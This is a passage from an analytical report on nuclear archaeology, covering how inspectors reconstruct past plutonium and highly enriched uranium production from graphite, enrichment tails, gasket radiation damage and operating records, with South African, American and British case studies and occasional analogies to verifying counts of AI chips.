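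Exposing a false declaration takes much less evidence than estimating total plutonium production. A detailed declaration implies what inspectors should find in every tank, so a single sample that clearly doesn't fit shows that something is wrong. To estimate a total, inspectors must rule out every other history that would fit the same samples, and there may be a great many. Similarly, in a late count of AI chips, a single undeclared rack would prove a declaration incomplete without revealing how many more there were.

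Reactor graphite and reprocessing waste are most useful as evidence when combined. For a future inspection of North Korea, Göttsche suggests combining waste samples with measurements at the Yongbyon reactor and satellite images of its operation. The graphite would give an estimate of all the plutonium the reactor made, but not of when it was made or how much the state separated. The waste could reveal individual campaigns. A government hiding some of its plutonium would have to invent a history consistent with both the graphite and the waste, and with its own operating records.

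## Uranium evidence in enrichment plants and their waste

An enrichment plant has no strong neutron flux to alter its structure, so inspectors look first at its waste, called tails. In Fetter's example, the same quantity of tails could come from making a small amount of highly enriched uranium or forty times as much reactor fuel, so quantity alone does not show which the plant made. But natural uranium also contains a third isotope, uranium-234, and the amount left in the tails depends on how far the plant enriched its product.

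### The uranium-234 signal

Uranium-234 makes up about 54 parts per million of natural uranium by weight. Its atoms are four mass units lighter than those of uranium-238, while uranium-235 atoms are three units lighter, so each stage of an enrichment plant separates uranium-234 about a third more strongly than uranium-235.

The stages form a chain, called a cascade, and the feed enters partway along it. Each stage passes an enriched stream up the chain and a depleted stream down. If uranium had only two isotopes, operators could match the composition of streams wherever they met, and the tails would contain no information about the product. With three isotopes, they can match the streams in uranium-235 but not in uranium-234 as well. The uranium coming down from the upper stages has less uranium-234 than the fresh feed it joins, and the shortfall grows with the number of upper stages. Making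 HEU takes more upper stages than making LEU, so it leaves less uranium-234 in the tails.

Because uranium-234 is so scarce, Fetter's equations for the cascade simplify to

y_t ≈ y_f × (F/T) × (R_f^(−5/3) − R_p^(−5/3)) / (R_t^(−5/3) − R_p^(−5/3))

where y is the concentration of uranium-234, R is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, F/T is the mass of feed per unit mass of tails, and the subscripts f, p and t stand for feed, product and tails. As the product becomes more enriched, R_p^(−5/3) shrinks towards zero and F/T towards one, so the result levels off. Fetter's values for natural feed and tails at 0.2 percent uranium-235 show this.

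| Uranium-235 in the product (percent) | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.27 |
| 3 | 7.19 |
| 4 | 7.02 |
| 10 | 6.66 |
| 20 | 6.52 |
| 60 | 6.42 |
| 90 | 6.405 |

Tails from weapons-grade production contain about 6.4 parts per million of uranium-234, and tails from the production of 3 percent fuel contain about 7.2, or 12 percent more. Mass spectrometers can measure such concentrations to within 0.1 percent or better. Inspectors must also measure the uranium-235 in each container, because the uranium-234 concentration varies with it. In tails with 0.3 percent uranium-235, the corresponding figures are 12.6 and 13.8 parts per million.

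The uranium-234 content of the tails falls by 9 percent as product enrichment rises from 3 to 20 percent, but by less than 2 percent as it rises from 20 to 90 percent. Tails are therefore much more useful for distinguishing reactor fuel from HEU than for distinguishing one grade of HEU from another.

### Differences between ores

According to the formula, the uranium-234 in the tails is proportional to the uranium-234 in the feed. If an ore contained 11 percent less of it than usual, the tails from making reactor fuel would look just like those from making weapons-grade HEU.

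Natural variation is about this large. The uranium-235 content of ore varies by less than a tenth of a percent, but the uranium-234 content can vary by more than 10 percent. Uranium-238 decays into thorium, then protactinium, then uranium-234, and where there is moisture the thorium and protactinium can escape from the ore before they turn into uranium-234. Fetter cites samples from 16 widely separated sites in which the highest uranium-234 concentration was about 8 percent above the lowest.

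This matters less if a state made its HEU and LEU from the same source of ore, as small programmes probably did, because inspectors can then compare one batch of tails with another. Otherwise they need a sample of the ore, the unused feed, or product that they can match to its tails.

Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, tested how well inspectors could tell fuel production from HEU production without such a sample. Sharp simulated 5,000 sets of tails from making either 4 percent fuel or 93 percent HEU, drawing the uranium-234 content of the feed at random from a published range. The simulated inspectors assumed a uranium-234 content in the middle of that range, calculated the enrichment of the product, and classified any product above 10 percent as HEU.

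A standard reference puts the uranium-234 content of natural uranium at 50 to 59 parts per million, whereas a later study of ore samples suggests 51 to 54. The inspectors classified every set of tails correctly with the narrower range, but with the wider one they were wrong for roughly a quarter of the possible feeds, both when the plant had made fuel and when it had made HEU. The results differed because tails from 4 percent and 93 percent production differ by about 10 percent, which is more than the 6 percent spanned by the narrower range of ores but less than the 18 percent spanned by the wider one.

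Inspectors could make sure they catch all the HEU by assuming a different value for the feed, but this would cause more false alarms. Even a rough idea of which mines supplied the plant might narrow the range of feed values enough to avoid the extra false alarms.

### From enrichment to quantity

If inspectors know the concentrations of both isotopes in the feed and measure them in the tails, they can calculate the enrichment of the product and the ratio of product to tails. To convert that ratio into kilograms of product, they also need the total mass of the tails or the capacity of the plant.

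Sharp found that measurements good to 0.1 percent would determine the ratio to within 1 percent for 4 percent fuel, but only to within 13 percent for 90 percent HEU. The HEU result is worse because the uranium-234 curve is so flat that tails from 80 and 90 percent production differ by less than 0.1 percent. Measurements this precise therefore can't distinguish a smaller amount of purer material from a larger amount of less pure material. By comparison, the graphite method has a standard error of about 6.5 percent even when inspectors know little about how a reactor ran. If the composition of the feed is unknown, the mass of HEU can't be determined from the tails alone.

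A separate test uses the mass of tails that a plant produces each year. A plant with a capacity of 15,000 separative work units a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort) and tails at 0.2 percent would produce about 15 tons of tails a year if it made 4 percent fuel, and about 11.5 tons if it made 93 percent HEU. Sharp calculated that inspectors could distinguish the two cases if they knew the capacity to within 10 percent and the mass of tails exactly. A further error of 10 percent in the annual mass would make the cases overlap. To catch 95 percent of HEU production with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, inspectors would need to know the annual mass to within about 5 percent.

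Sharp concedes that inspectors probably cannot derive a plant's enrichment capacity to within 10 percent from evidence that nobody could have falsified. They may only be able to check that the declared capacity is consistent with electricity records and the number of machines, which they have counted in Iran.

To work out how much waste a plant produced in a given year, inspectors must also date the containers. Tails leave the cascade almost free of decay products. Uranium-235 then slowly decays into protactinium-231, and uranium-234 into thorium-230. If laboratories could measure these products to 0.1 percent, they could date a 20-year-old container to within about a week. This would be the average age of the contents, and a small plant might take months to fill one container. Sharp also assumes that inspectors can extract a sample with the decay products in their true proportions, which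 may be difficult, and leaves it to further research to develop a technique.

### Mixed and missing tails

This analysis works best for a small plant with one feed and one product. The large American cascades sometimes produced LEU and HEU at the same time, which would leave an intermediate amount of uranium-234 in the tails. Inspectors could check whether a measurement agreed with the operating records, but other operating histories might fit the measurement equally well.

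The United States also enriched uranium recovered from irradiated reactor fuel, which contains additional isotopes such as uranium-236. Fetter did not consider this a major problem as long as inspectors knew the composition of the feed, because each extra isotope provides another equation. In practice, the uranium's path was complicated. The plants at Portsmouth and Oak Ridge made most of the HEU, and they took in LEU from a third plant at Paducah, which often ran on irradiated uranium.

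Much of the evidence has since disappeared through ordinary industrial use. American operators fed more than half of the relevant tails at Paducah back into the cascades to extract more uranium-235, and Russia has also re-enriched tails. Manufacturers of armour-piercing munitions may have used as much as a tenth of the American stock. In 2008 the United States completed two plants to convert the remaining half a million tons into a more stable oxide. Conversion leaves the uranium isotopes unchanged but is likely to disturb the decay products that inspectors would use for dating. Sharp expected that within 20 years it would be all but impossible to learn anything about American HEU production from the tails.

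A state might also hide tails. Fetter considered this perhaps the most severe limitation of the method, but thought it would be hard to do on a large scale. He estimated that concealing 10 percent of American HEU production would require hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium, which aerial radiation surveys might find.

That figure looks several times too high. *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants* (Philippe and Glaser, 2014) reports that the United States made about 1,040 tons of HEU at Oak Ridge and Portsmouth. Fetter's own figure is 5.5 kilograms of HEU per ton of tails, so making a tenth of that HEU would have left about 19,000 tons of tails, enough to fill some 2,000 large storage cylinders. Sharp counts 25 kilograms of HEU as one weapon's worth, and the tails from making that much would weigh less than 5 tons and fit into a single cylinder.

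Researchers disagree about how much protection the tails offer against such cheating. Connick, Hirst and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, call hiding the containers "trivially easy". Sharp argues that making the remaining evidence consistent is the hard part, and considers how the operator of a small plant similar to South Africa's might conceal 55 kilograms of HEU.

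If the state hid a year's tails and said the plant had been shut down, the dates on the other containers would show the gap. The state would have to alter its feed and electricity records to match the claimed shutdown, and hope that no staff revealed the lie. If it instead claimed to have made LEU that year, it could account for the electricity but would have to explain why tons of LEU were missing along with the tails.

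A subtler method is to divert a little HEU each year, so that no gap appears. Sharp calculates that a 10 percent uncertainty in the plant's capacity would conceal only about 5 kilograms a year for seven years, well short of 55 kilograms. But the total of 35 kilograms is still more than enough for one weapon.

The state could also alter the tails by mixing them. Two parts of tails from producing 93 percent HEU mixed with one part from producing 1 percent uranium would have the same uranium-234 content as tails from producing 4 percent fuel. If the two differed in age, the mixture would have a misleading date, which might contradict the dates of other containers. If they were about the same age, the fraud would be very difficult to detect, but the state would need a source of tails from 1 percent uranium production that inspectors did not know about.

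Sharp's argument is convincing when a state wants to divert a large share of the output of a small plant that has good records and still holds most of its tails. It is weaker when a state has a large programme and has already sold, mixed and re-enriched its tails, because that state would have little trouble explaining another missing cylinder.

### Deposits inside the plant

Enrichment plants retain some of the uranium they process. Philippe and Glaser studied gaseous diffusion, an older method in which compressors force uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules pass slightly more readily. Diffusion plants made 57 percent of the world's HEU, and the last of them closed in 2013. When moist air leaked in, the water reacted with the gas to form solid particles, which the barriers trapped. Each barrier therefore holds uranium from its own position in the cascade,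 and as each particle ages, its uranium-234 decays into thorium-230.

Philippe and Glaser calculate that a single barrier tube, out of several million in a plant, could contain enough uranium for analysts to distinguish between some possible operating histories. If analysts could date individual particles to within two or three months, they might reconstruct when the plant was running and when it was shut down.

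The amount of deposited uranium is a much poorer guide. For the French military plant at Pierrelatte, Philippe and Glaser's model predicts that each tube in the lowest section would collect 0.13 milligrams of one uranium compound a year. The tubes that operators removed after the first two and a half years had collected 40 to 80 milligrams a year. Philippe and Glaser take this to mean that the plant was not working as designed. An inspector inferring output from the deposits would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

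Pierrelatte's HEU output was estimated differently, from published details of its equipment. The number of stages and the gas flow in the final section implied about 580 kilograms a year. Some compressors had run for about 205,000 hours, or 23.4 years, by the time the plant closed, giving a total of 14 ± 2 tons. Earlier published estimates were 35 ± 5 tons. The new figure assumes that the plant did not also make 25 percent uranium as a final product. Even so, the two estimates are so far apart that at least one of the stated uncertainties must be much too small.

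Decommissioning destroys this kind of evidence. At Pierrelatte, workers removed much of the uranium with a reactive gas, then ground up the barriers, mixed them and sealed them in concrete. Britain recycled 99 percent of the 160,000 tons of metal and concrete from its diffusion plant at Capenhurst. Philippe and Glaser urge governments to keep some contaminated barriers intact, or at least to analyse them before disposal.

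Pipes can also retain uranium. Willingham, Naes and colleagues (2015), in *Secondary ion mass spectrometry signatures for verifying declarations of fissile-material production*, reported the first direct analysis of this kind on components from an enrichment facility. The corrosion on one piece of pipe had a ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 of 0.0116, with an error of 16 percent, compared with 0.00725 in natural uranium, so the pipe had been in contact with slightly enriched material. The composition was uniform to a depth of about 23.5 micrometres, so this piece had no layers from which to reconstruct a sequence of enrichment campaigns.

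### Radiation damage in gaskets

Connick and colleagues at MIT proposed measuring the damage that uranium's radiation does to the plant. Uranium emits alpha particles (helium nuclei). Most come from uranium-234, because it decays thousands of times faster than the other isotopes. Uranium-234 emits about 85 percent of the alpha particles from 4 percent LEU and 97 percent of those from 93 percent HEU.

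The pipes of a centrifuge plant may have gaskets made of PTFE (Teflon). Alpha particles penetrate about 21 micrometres into it and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more readily, so irradiated PTFE releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Because the breaks are permanent, a laboratory could measure this heat years later and estimate the total dose.

The number of alpha particles striking each square centimetre of a pipe's wall per year is

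Φ = (D × N / 4) × Σ f_i λ_i

where D is the diameter of the pipe, N is the number of gas molecules per cubic centimetre, f_i is the fraction of the uranium that is isotope i, and λ_i is the fraction of that isotope that decays each year. Connick and colleagues assumed a pipe 5 centimetres wide, with gas at about a fifteenth of atmospheric pressure.

As a substitute for uranium, the researchers used helium ions from an accelerator, which they fired into small discs of PTFE film at nearly the same energy as uranium's alpha particles. They irradiated 12 discs at each of four exposures, from 10⁸ to 10¹¹ ions per square centimetre, and kept 20 unirradiated discs for comparison. They melted every disc, cooled it at a controlled rate and measured the heat it gave off. They then fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate the heat expected after a year's exposure to uranium of different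 enrichments. The particle numbers in the table below come from applying the formula to their assumed pipe.

| Uranium in the pipe for one year | Alpha particles per square centimetre | Heat on solidifying (joules per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.9 |
| 5 percent (reactor fuel) | 3 billion | 20.5 |
| 20 percent | 11 billion | 22.9 |
| 90 percent (weapons-grade) | 56 billion | 27.3 |

The differences were all statistically significant, and Connick and colleagues describe the sensitivity as better than one weapon's quantity of HEU. The experiment is good evidence that PTFE responds measurably to such small doses, but the one-weapon sensitivity also depends on the assumed plant. The dose depends on the gas's composition and pressure and on how long it surrounded the gasket, so inspectors would need to know the flow through the pipe to convert the dose into kilograms.

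A single gasket would also leave an ambiguity like the one in the tails. The same dose could come from a given amount of 90 percent HEU or from about 280 times as much 5 percent LEU. Inspectors could rule out the LEU if they found no sign of such a large quantity, or they could take a second gasket from elsewhere in the cascade. In principle, they could use samples from N places to reconstruct up to N − 1 campaigns with different final enrichments.

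The group also cut irradiated PTFE into slices about a micrometre thick and measured them one by one. As expected, the extra heat disappeared at a depth of about 20 micrometres, so the plastic below that depth can serve as an unirradiated sample from the same gasket. The depth profile might also expose a forgery, because a beam from an accelerator damages the plastic to a more uniform depth than a gas that emits particles in all directions. But Connick (2022) found in *Assessing differential scanning calorimetry as a retrospective dosimetry method* that the thin slices give less precise results than whole discs.

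Later work has extended the idea to other materials. In *Measuring Forensic Signatures of Historical Uranium Enrichment in PCTFE*, Nguyen, Connick and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a related plastic that contains chlorine. In *Uranium Enrichment Signatures of Fluorinated Epoxy*, Reinfurt (2023) found that alpha radiation changes the temperature at which a type of epoxy softens. The change was detectable at doses equivalent to those from enriching roughly one "significant quantity", the IAEA's measure of the material needed for a bomb. *Radiation Physics and Chemistry* published the original PTFE study in October 2024.

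The method has not yet been shown to work on gaskets from a real plant. *Using Irradiated Polymers to Forensically Reconstruct Uranium Enrichment* (Short, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that remain outside the laboratory. Researchers still need to determine how many measurements each plastic requires and account for the corrosion deposits that form inside enrichment equipment. These deposits contain uranium, so they could keep irradiating a gasket long after the plant had closed. Maintenance also limits the record, because a replacement gasket covers only the period since its installation.

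*A proof of principle nuclear forensics technique for determining ²³⁵U enrichment* reports the closest thing to a field test. Instead of a gasket, a researcher working with the MIT group examined steel from a transport or storage cylinder that had held uranium hexafluoride. The researcher concluded that such cylinders contain significant forensic information, but the uranium in this one was natural, so the test could not show whether the method would identify HEU.

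### Why enrichment history is harder to recover

Connick and colleagues put the uncertainty in the world's past HEU production at plus or minus 120 tons, enough for about 5,000 weapons, citing a 2015 report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Almost all of it is uncertainty about Russia. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) gives the same 120 tons for Russia alone, based on analyst Pavel Podvig's estimate of a 737-ton stock. It lists uncertainties of only 6 tons for France and 4 tons for China, which would add almost nothing to the total if the errors are independent. It also cites an estimate of 128 tons, plus or minus 8, for Russia's weapons plutonium, so the uncertainty for Russian HEU is more than two and a half times as large in proportion to the stock.

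Neither Russian figure comes from measurements of old plants, so the comparison does not show how well the physical methods would work. But there are good reasons to expect less from them for uranium than for plutonium. Reactor graphite accumulates evidence of the total fluence from every load of fuel. A sample of tails indicates how far the plant enriched one batch of uranium, so inspectors need the rest of the tails to find out how much the plant made. Gaskets are attractive partly because they also accumulate a total, although replacing them removes that record.

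The starting point is also less certain than it is for graphite. The impurities in graphite begin with well-known isotope ratios, but the uranium-234 in the feed varies from mine to mine by about as much as the signal inspectors look for. Tails are also easier to move than a reactor core, because they sit in containers that a state can hide, sell or feed back into the plant. AI chips are more like tails, because their owners can move or scrap them before anyone counts them.

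Some of the gap may reflect a lack of research. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's first study found no readily usable trace of past HEU production, and funding went to plutonium research instead. Wood and colleagues wrote that in the following 20 years little had been achieved, or even attempted, for HEU. A decade later, Göttsche wrote that methods for reconstructing enrichment still existed only "to a limited extent". No enrichment method has had a blind trial like the one at Trawsfynydd, so there is no measured error to compare with the graphite method's 5 percent.

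## Operating records and national material accounts

Physical evidence from a reactor or enrichment plant is much more useful to inspectors who know how the facility ran. Wood and colleagues calculated that fairly good knowledge of the operating conditions cut the standard error of the graphite method from 6.5 to 2.6 percent. Most of that knowledge comes from records that the inspected state wrote and stored, so inspectors also need ways to check the records.

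### What the records contain

For a production reactor, Fetter suggests asking for the mass, initial enrichment and burnup of each load of fuel, the reactor's power over time, and the flow and temperature of its coolant. Inspectors could also ask about the rest of the nuclear industry, including uranium mining and purchases, fuel fabrication, electricity or heat production, and reprocessing. Many of these figures depend on one another, so inspectors can calculate one from the others and compare the result with the recorded value.

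| Recorded figure | Independent check |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | Coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise |
| Energy produced between refuellings | Mass of discharged fuel × its average burnup |
| Plutonium separated | Plutonium in the fuel sent for reprocessing, less the amount in waste |
| Uranium fed into an enrichment plant | Product plus tails, for total uranium and for uranium-235 |
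| Enrichment work done | Electricity consumption and hours of operation |
| Uranium metal produced | Calcium or magnesium in the leftover slag |

Suppose a state ran a reactor at 100 megawatts for 300 days and irradiated 100 tons of fuel, and now wants to hide half the fuel and the 15 kilograms of plutonium in it. It could cut the recorded running time to 150 days. It would then have to shorten the coolant charts, remove 50 tons of uranium from the fuel factory's accounts, and make matching changes to the records of the conversion plant and the mine.

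Fetter thought that people who knew the facilities intimately could still invent a consistent false history. Genuine records can be wrong too, either by mistake or because the operators wrote false entries at the time.

### Old paper and computer files

Forensic laboratories can test whether a document is as old as its date. Fetter was fairly confident about this because a country has a limited number of paper mills, and the fibres in their paper and the composition of ink change over the years. Investigators could compare a logbook, including officials' signatures, with other documents from the same country and period.

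In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) are less hopeful about dating records by their paper. Its age is hard to determine to within a few decades, and a forger might have kept old blank sheets. Ink is often more informative, because its dyes and solvents indicate when manufacturers sold it and because it degrades with time. The rate of degradation depends on storage conditions, so laboratories can compare the ages of pages from one archive more reliably than they can date a single page.

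Handwriting also leaves faint impressions on the sheets underneath. Examiners can detect these up to seven sheets down, in documents up to 60 years old, and use them to work out the order in which someone wrote the pages. A replacement page in the middle of a logbook might therefore stand out. But all these tests concern when someone made an entry. They would miss a false power level that an operator wrote down on the day, because the paper, ink and impressions would all be genuine.

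Computer files have no ink or impressions to examine. Fetter warned in 1993 that states with recent programmes had probably stored their operating histories on computers and could alter these records easily and without detection. Digital files also need continual maintenance, whereas paper can last for decades if kept.

A partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Almost any change to the file would produce a different code. Reistad and colleagues published the hash of a file holding one week of data from a Norwegian reactor, so that later analysts can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the team obtained it in July 2021. The data dated from 2010, however, and the hash can't reveal changes made in the intervening 11 years. Any hash, including one of a chip company's sales database, can reveal only changes made after somebody computes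 it.

### A trial on a Norwegian reactor

The file came from what Reistad and colleagues believe was the first attempt to reconstruct a reactor's history from its documents. They studied JEEP II, a 2-megawatt research reactor at Kjeller in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators kept handwritten logbooks throughout, noting readings at least once an hour and every start-up and shutdown. Chart recorders also drew sensor readings on rolls of paper, about 700 metres in a typical year. Only about 75 rolls remain, covering 2008 to 2013, on shelves labelled with an instruction to discard the rolls after five years. Digital recorders, which gradually replaced the chart recorders, stored a reading every 20 seconds.

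The team compared readings from two kinds of sensor over a week in early 2010. Thermometers measured how much the coolant warmed as it passed through the core, which was 6.15 degrees Celsius at full power. Ionisation chambers around the reactor tank produced a current that rose and fell with the radiation. The two sensors respond to different physical effects. The temperatures were recorded on paper and the currents in a digital file, so a forger would have had to alter both records and the handwritten logbook.

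According to the records for 6 February, the reactor ran at full power except during six shutdowns, producing 67.1 percent of its maximum possible output that day. The shutdowns therefore averaged about 80 minutes, within the usual range of 40 to 180. Over the week, the reactor produced 9.36 megawatt-days of energy. A plutonium-production reactor that produced that much energy would have made about nine grams of plutonium, by Fetter's rule of one gram per megawatt-day. Analysts could in principle repeat the calculation for every week of a reactor's life and add up the results.

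This was an easy test. JEEP II's design and routines hardly changed in 52 years, nobody was trying to deceive the team, and an experienced staff member explained entries that outsiders would have struggled to interpret. The published analysis covers only one week and concentrates on the reactor's power. To trace the fuel, analysts would also need the loading and discharge records.

Military archives may be less complete, though the operating records of many, perhaps all, American production reactors reportedly survive. North Korea handed over 18,000 pages in 2008 to support a declaration of its plutonium, but little is publicly known about what came of them. Reistad and colleagues accept that inspectors with reasonable doubts about a set of documents would probably go back to physical samples. They also wonder why a state would forge its records when it could claim to have lost them. That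 claim would be hard to disprove, because honest governments lose records too.

### South Africa opens its books

South Africa is probably the most thorough case of inspectors reconstructing a national account from records. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons with HEU that a single pilot enrichment plant produced between 1978 and 1989. The government then dismantled the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and in October gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that did not mention a weapons programme. The agency's member states asked it to verify that the inventory was complete.

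According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and then obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption since 1980, the records of a second plant that made LEU, and a history of uranium movements, including imports. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some of the imported uranium to protect its suppliers.

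Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked a random selection for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. The electricity data, the registers of feed and product, and the records of which parts of the plant had been available all agreed with the declared output. But the amount of uranium-235 that had entered the plant did not match the amount in its product and tails, and the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy".

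In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors were not entirely surprised. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one member of the inspection team says that the country had clearly made more highly enriched uranium than it needed to fuel its research reactor. The inspectors had been checking how much material there was, and they could not have determined its purpose from a complete inventory alone.

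Another inspector describes reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. South Africa did not let the team take the records out of the country but allowed it to take samples of paper and ink. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated the samples, and all got the correct dates. The inspector had never doubted the records, because the people who wrote them had individual habits that seemed impossible to fake. The laboratory results support this impression.

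The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the team had examined many thousands of records by September 1993. South African officials had also supplied technical reports on matters such as chemical losses specific to the plant's process. Their explanations substantially reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA judged it reasonable to conclude that the declared HEU was consistent with both the uranium-235 balance and the amount the plant could have produced.

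### The 526-kilogram uncertainty

This conclusion was weaker than it sounds, because nobody had measured the tails properly. The plant's managers weighed and analysed their enriched uranium carefully but thought the tails had little financial value. About 371 tons of tails were stored in some 600 cylinders. Operators had filled most of these in five or six layers, and the uranium-235 content of the tails had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the plant's life.

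Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows why this mattered so much. Inspectors can calculate how much uranium-235 should be in the HEU by subtraction:

uranium-235 in HEU = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in LEU − uranium-235 in tails

South Africa estimated that the tails contained 0.456 percent uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. For 370,643 kilograms of tails, that error equals 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Two standard errors come to 526 kilograms, the uncertainty South Africa announced. Cochran's best estimate of the uranium-235 in the HEU was 758 kilograms, so the true amount could have been anywhere from about 230 to 1,280 kilograms.

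South African officials said that the 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy, so by their account the discrepancy was less than about 105 kilograms. Cochran guessed that it was at least 88 kilograms, because otherwise the officials would probably have said "six times", but he acknowledged that it might be smaller.

A gap of 105 kilograms is 0.4 of a standard error, so it gave no statistical reason to suspect South Africa of hiding anything. But the test was unlikely to detect a hidden store, since even a missing 300 kilograms would have been within two standard errors. Cochran calculated that the unexplained uranium would have been enough for about two more weapons of South Africa's simple design. It would have been enough for seven or eight weapons of a more advanced design, which Cochran says needs 12.5 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

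The IAEA based its comparison with the plant's capacity on operating records and supporting technical data, so the comparison provided separate support for South Africa's declaration. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong that support is, because the IAEA did not publish a margin of error for the comparison. Göttsche notes that the agency could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more HEU than it declared.

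Cochran mainly criticized South Africa for treating the missing uranium as though it had already been found in the tails. A more accurate measurement might find it there, but it could just as easily show that the tails contained less uranium-235 than expected, which would make the gap larger. Cochran urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to measure the tails again.

### Closing the account

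South Africa and the IAEA kept measuring after 1993. The work took years and included small quantities of HEU in thousands of waste drums, according to Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). The results slightly increased the declared stock. Choosing which drums to measure was difficult. An inspector in PNNL's conversations remembers that the drums stood in rows on a hill inhabited by cobras and pythons, and that a properly random sample might require the last drum in the last row. Göttsche reports that after the remeasurement, the inspectors finally stated that the HEU was fully accounted for.

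In its safeguards statement for 2010, the IAEA formally concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. That was 19 years after the original declaration. Some of the delay was legal, because the IAEA draws this conclusion only for states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives it broader access, and South Africa did not adopt one until 2002.

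The programme was also small. Albright estimates that the pilot plant made about 990 kilograms of HEU, with an average enrichment of 68 percent. The United States made roughly a thousand times as much. Although South Africa had cooperated extensively, kept its records for far longer than required and produced all its HEU in one plant, inspectors still needed years of new measurements before they were satisfied.

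### American and British self-audits

The United States and Britain are the only nuclear-weapon states that have published accounts of their military stocks that include information on past production. Both had complete access to their own sites and no obvious reason to deceive themselves, so their errors suggest how accurate an honest account can be.

The 2.4-ton shortfall in the American plutonium stock in 2009 was about 2 percent of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired, a good result by the standards of the physical methods. In its 1996 declaration, the Department of Energy attributed 68 percent of the inventory difference then to the years before the late 1960s, when instruments and computer models of reactors were less accurate. The department also cited plutonium stuck in equipment, accidental spills, and recording and rounding errors. The difference for highly enriched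 uranium was about 3 tons.

Göttsche describes much larger changes in the estimates for waste. In 1996 the department believed that 3.4 tons of plutonium had gone into waste, but later assessments raised this to 12.7 tons, more than a tenth of all plutonium produced. Officials had already known about 3.7 tons of the increase but had not classified it as waste. The other 5.6 tons is more than twice the 2.4-ton gap in the stock, so individual entries in an account can be much less accurate than the final difference suggests. At Hanford, one crib, a structure for draining liquid waste into the ground, may have held 150 kilograms of plutonium instead of the 27 kilograms previously assumed. The plutonium was concentrated enough that water could have set off a nuclear chain reaction.

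British officials had a more basic problem. In a 2006 account of the country's military HEU, they acknowledged that earlier staff had destroyed many records from the programme's first years. Some of the surviving figures were rounded, and others had no unit of mass, so a reader might not know whether they were in grams or kilograms. Britain's first declaration, in 1998, had given its entire military stock in a single sentence: 7.6 tons of plutonium, 21.9 tons of HEU and 15,000 tons of other uranium.

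An outside inspector using the same records could hardly have done better, and would also have had to consider whether each gap was deliberate. In the American case, the worst errors came from the oldest part of the programme, which probably also has the poorest records.

### How little governments have used forensic methods

None of the published declarations that Göttsche reviewed, including the American and British accounts, mentions using nuclear archaeology. Governments may have used it and kept the results secret, or used it after Göttsche wrote most of the article in 2020 and 2021. But there is no public forensic estimate for a whole country to compare with a complete set of accounts, since the successful test at Trawsfynydd covered only one reactor.

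Inspectors have used some forensic measurements to check declarations. In 1992, waste samples showed that North Korea's account was false, but not how much plutonium it had made. In South Africa, the IAEA analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium, and measured the isotopic composition of some of the tails. But it based its conclusion mainly on the operating records, and resolved the remaining doubts by measuring how much uranium was in the tails and waste.

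Better forensic methods would not have prevented the largest American errors. Reactor graphite can improve an estimate of how much plutonium a reactor made, but it contains no information about how much later went into a waste tank or a crib. Göttsche therefore recommends research on methods for estimating losses as well as production, including extensive measurements at waste and weapons-test sites. He expects the field to need at least another decade to fully develop and test its methods.

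### Combining records with measurements

Records are most valuable for tracing things that no longer exist or have moved. South Africa's feed registers showed how much natural uranium had gone into the plant, which inspectors could not have learned by examining the empty building. Records can also give dates, identify who received a shipment and explain why a plant stopped. These details help inspectors choose better places to sample and interpret the results more accurately.

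Measurements can supply figures that nobody wrote down. Even honest records could not have given an accurate value for South Africa's tails, because the staff had never measured one. New measurements could still provide it years later because the cylinders were still there. A measurement can also contradict a false entry, even if the ink and date are authentic.

Neither approach works where both the records and the material are gone. South Africa kept no accounts of the natural and depleted uranium it transferred to the weapons programme, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA found no sign that substantial amounts were missing, but it had no transfer records to check the returned material against.

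The South African government had destroyed most of its secret weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's announcement. The inspectors then recommended destroying the remaining weapons archive after a three-month delay, because anyone who obtained it could use it to build a bomb. One of them recalls filling large trucks with paper and burning it in the desert. Destroying the archive was sensible as disarmament, but it left less evidence for later checks of the inspectors' work.

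Before the fire, the team used the archive to account for the weapons themselves. South African engineers had numbered the components and kept a logbook of how they built each completed weapon. Two inspectors spent about four days in a vault comparing the numbers in the logbooks with those on the surviving parts, and the numbers matched. The inspectors could not trace some parts this way because nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first demonstration device or the experimental models. But where numbers and logbooks survived, they could identify individual parts without estimating an average concentration or multiplying a small error by 371 tons.

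## Iraq's missiles and Iran's centrifuges as counts of manufactured items

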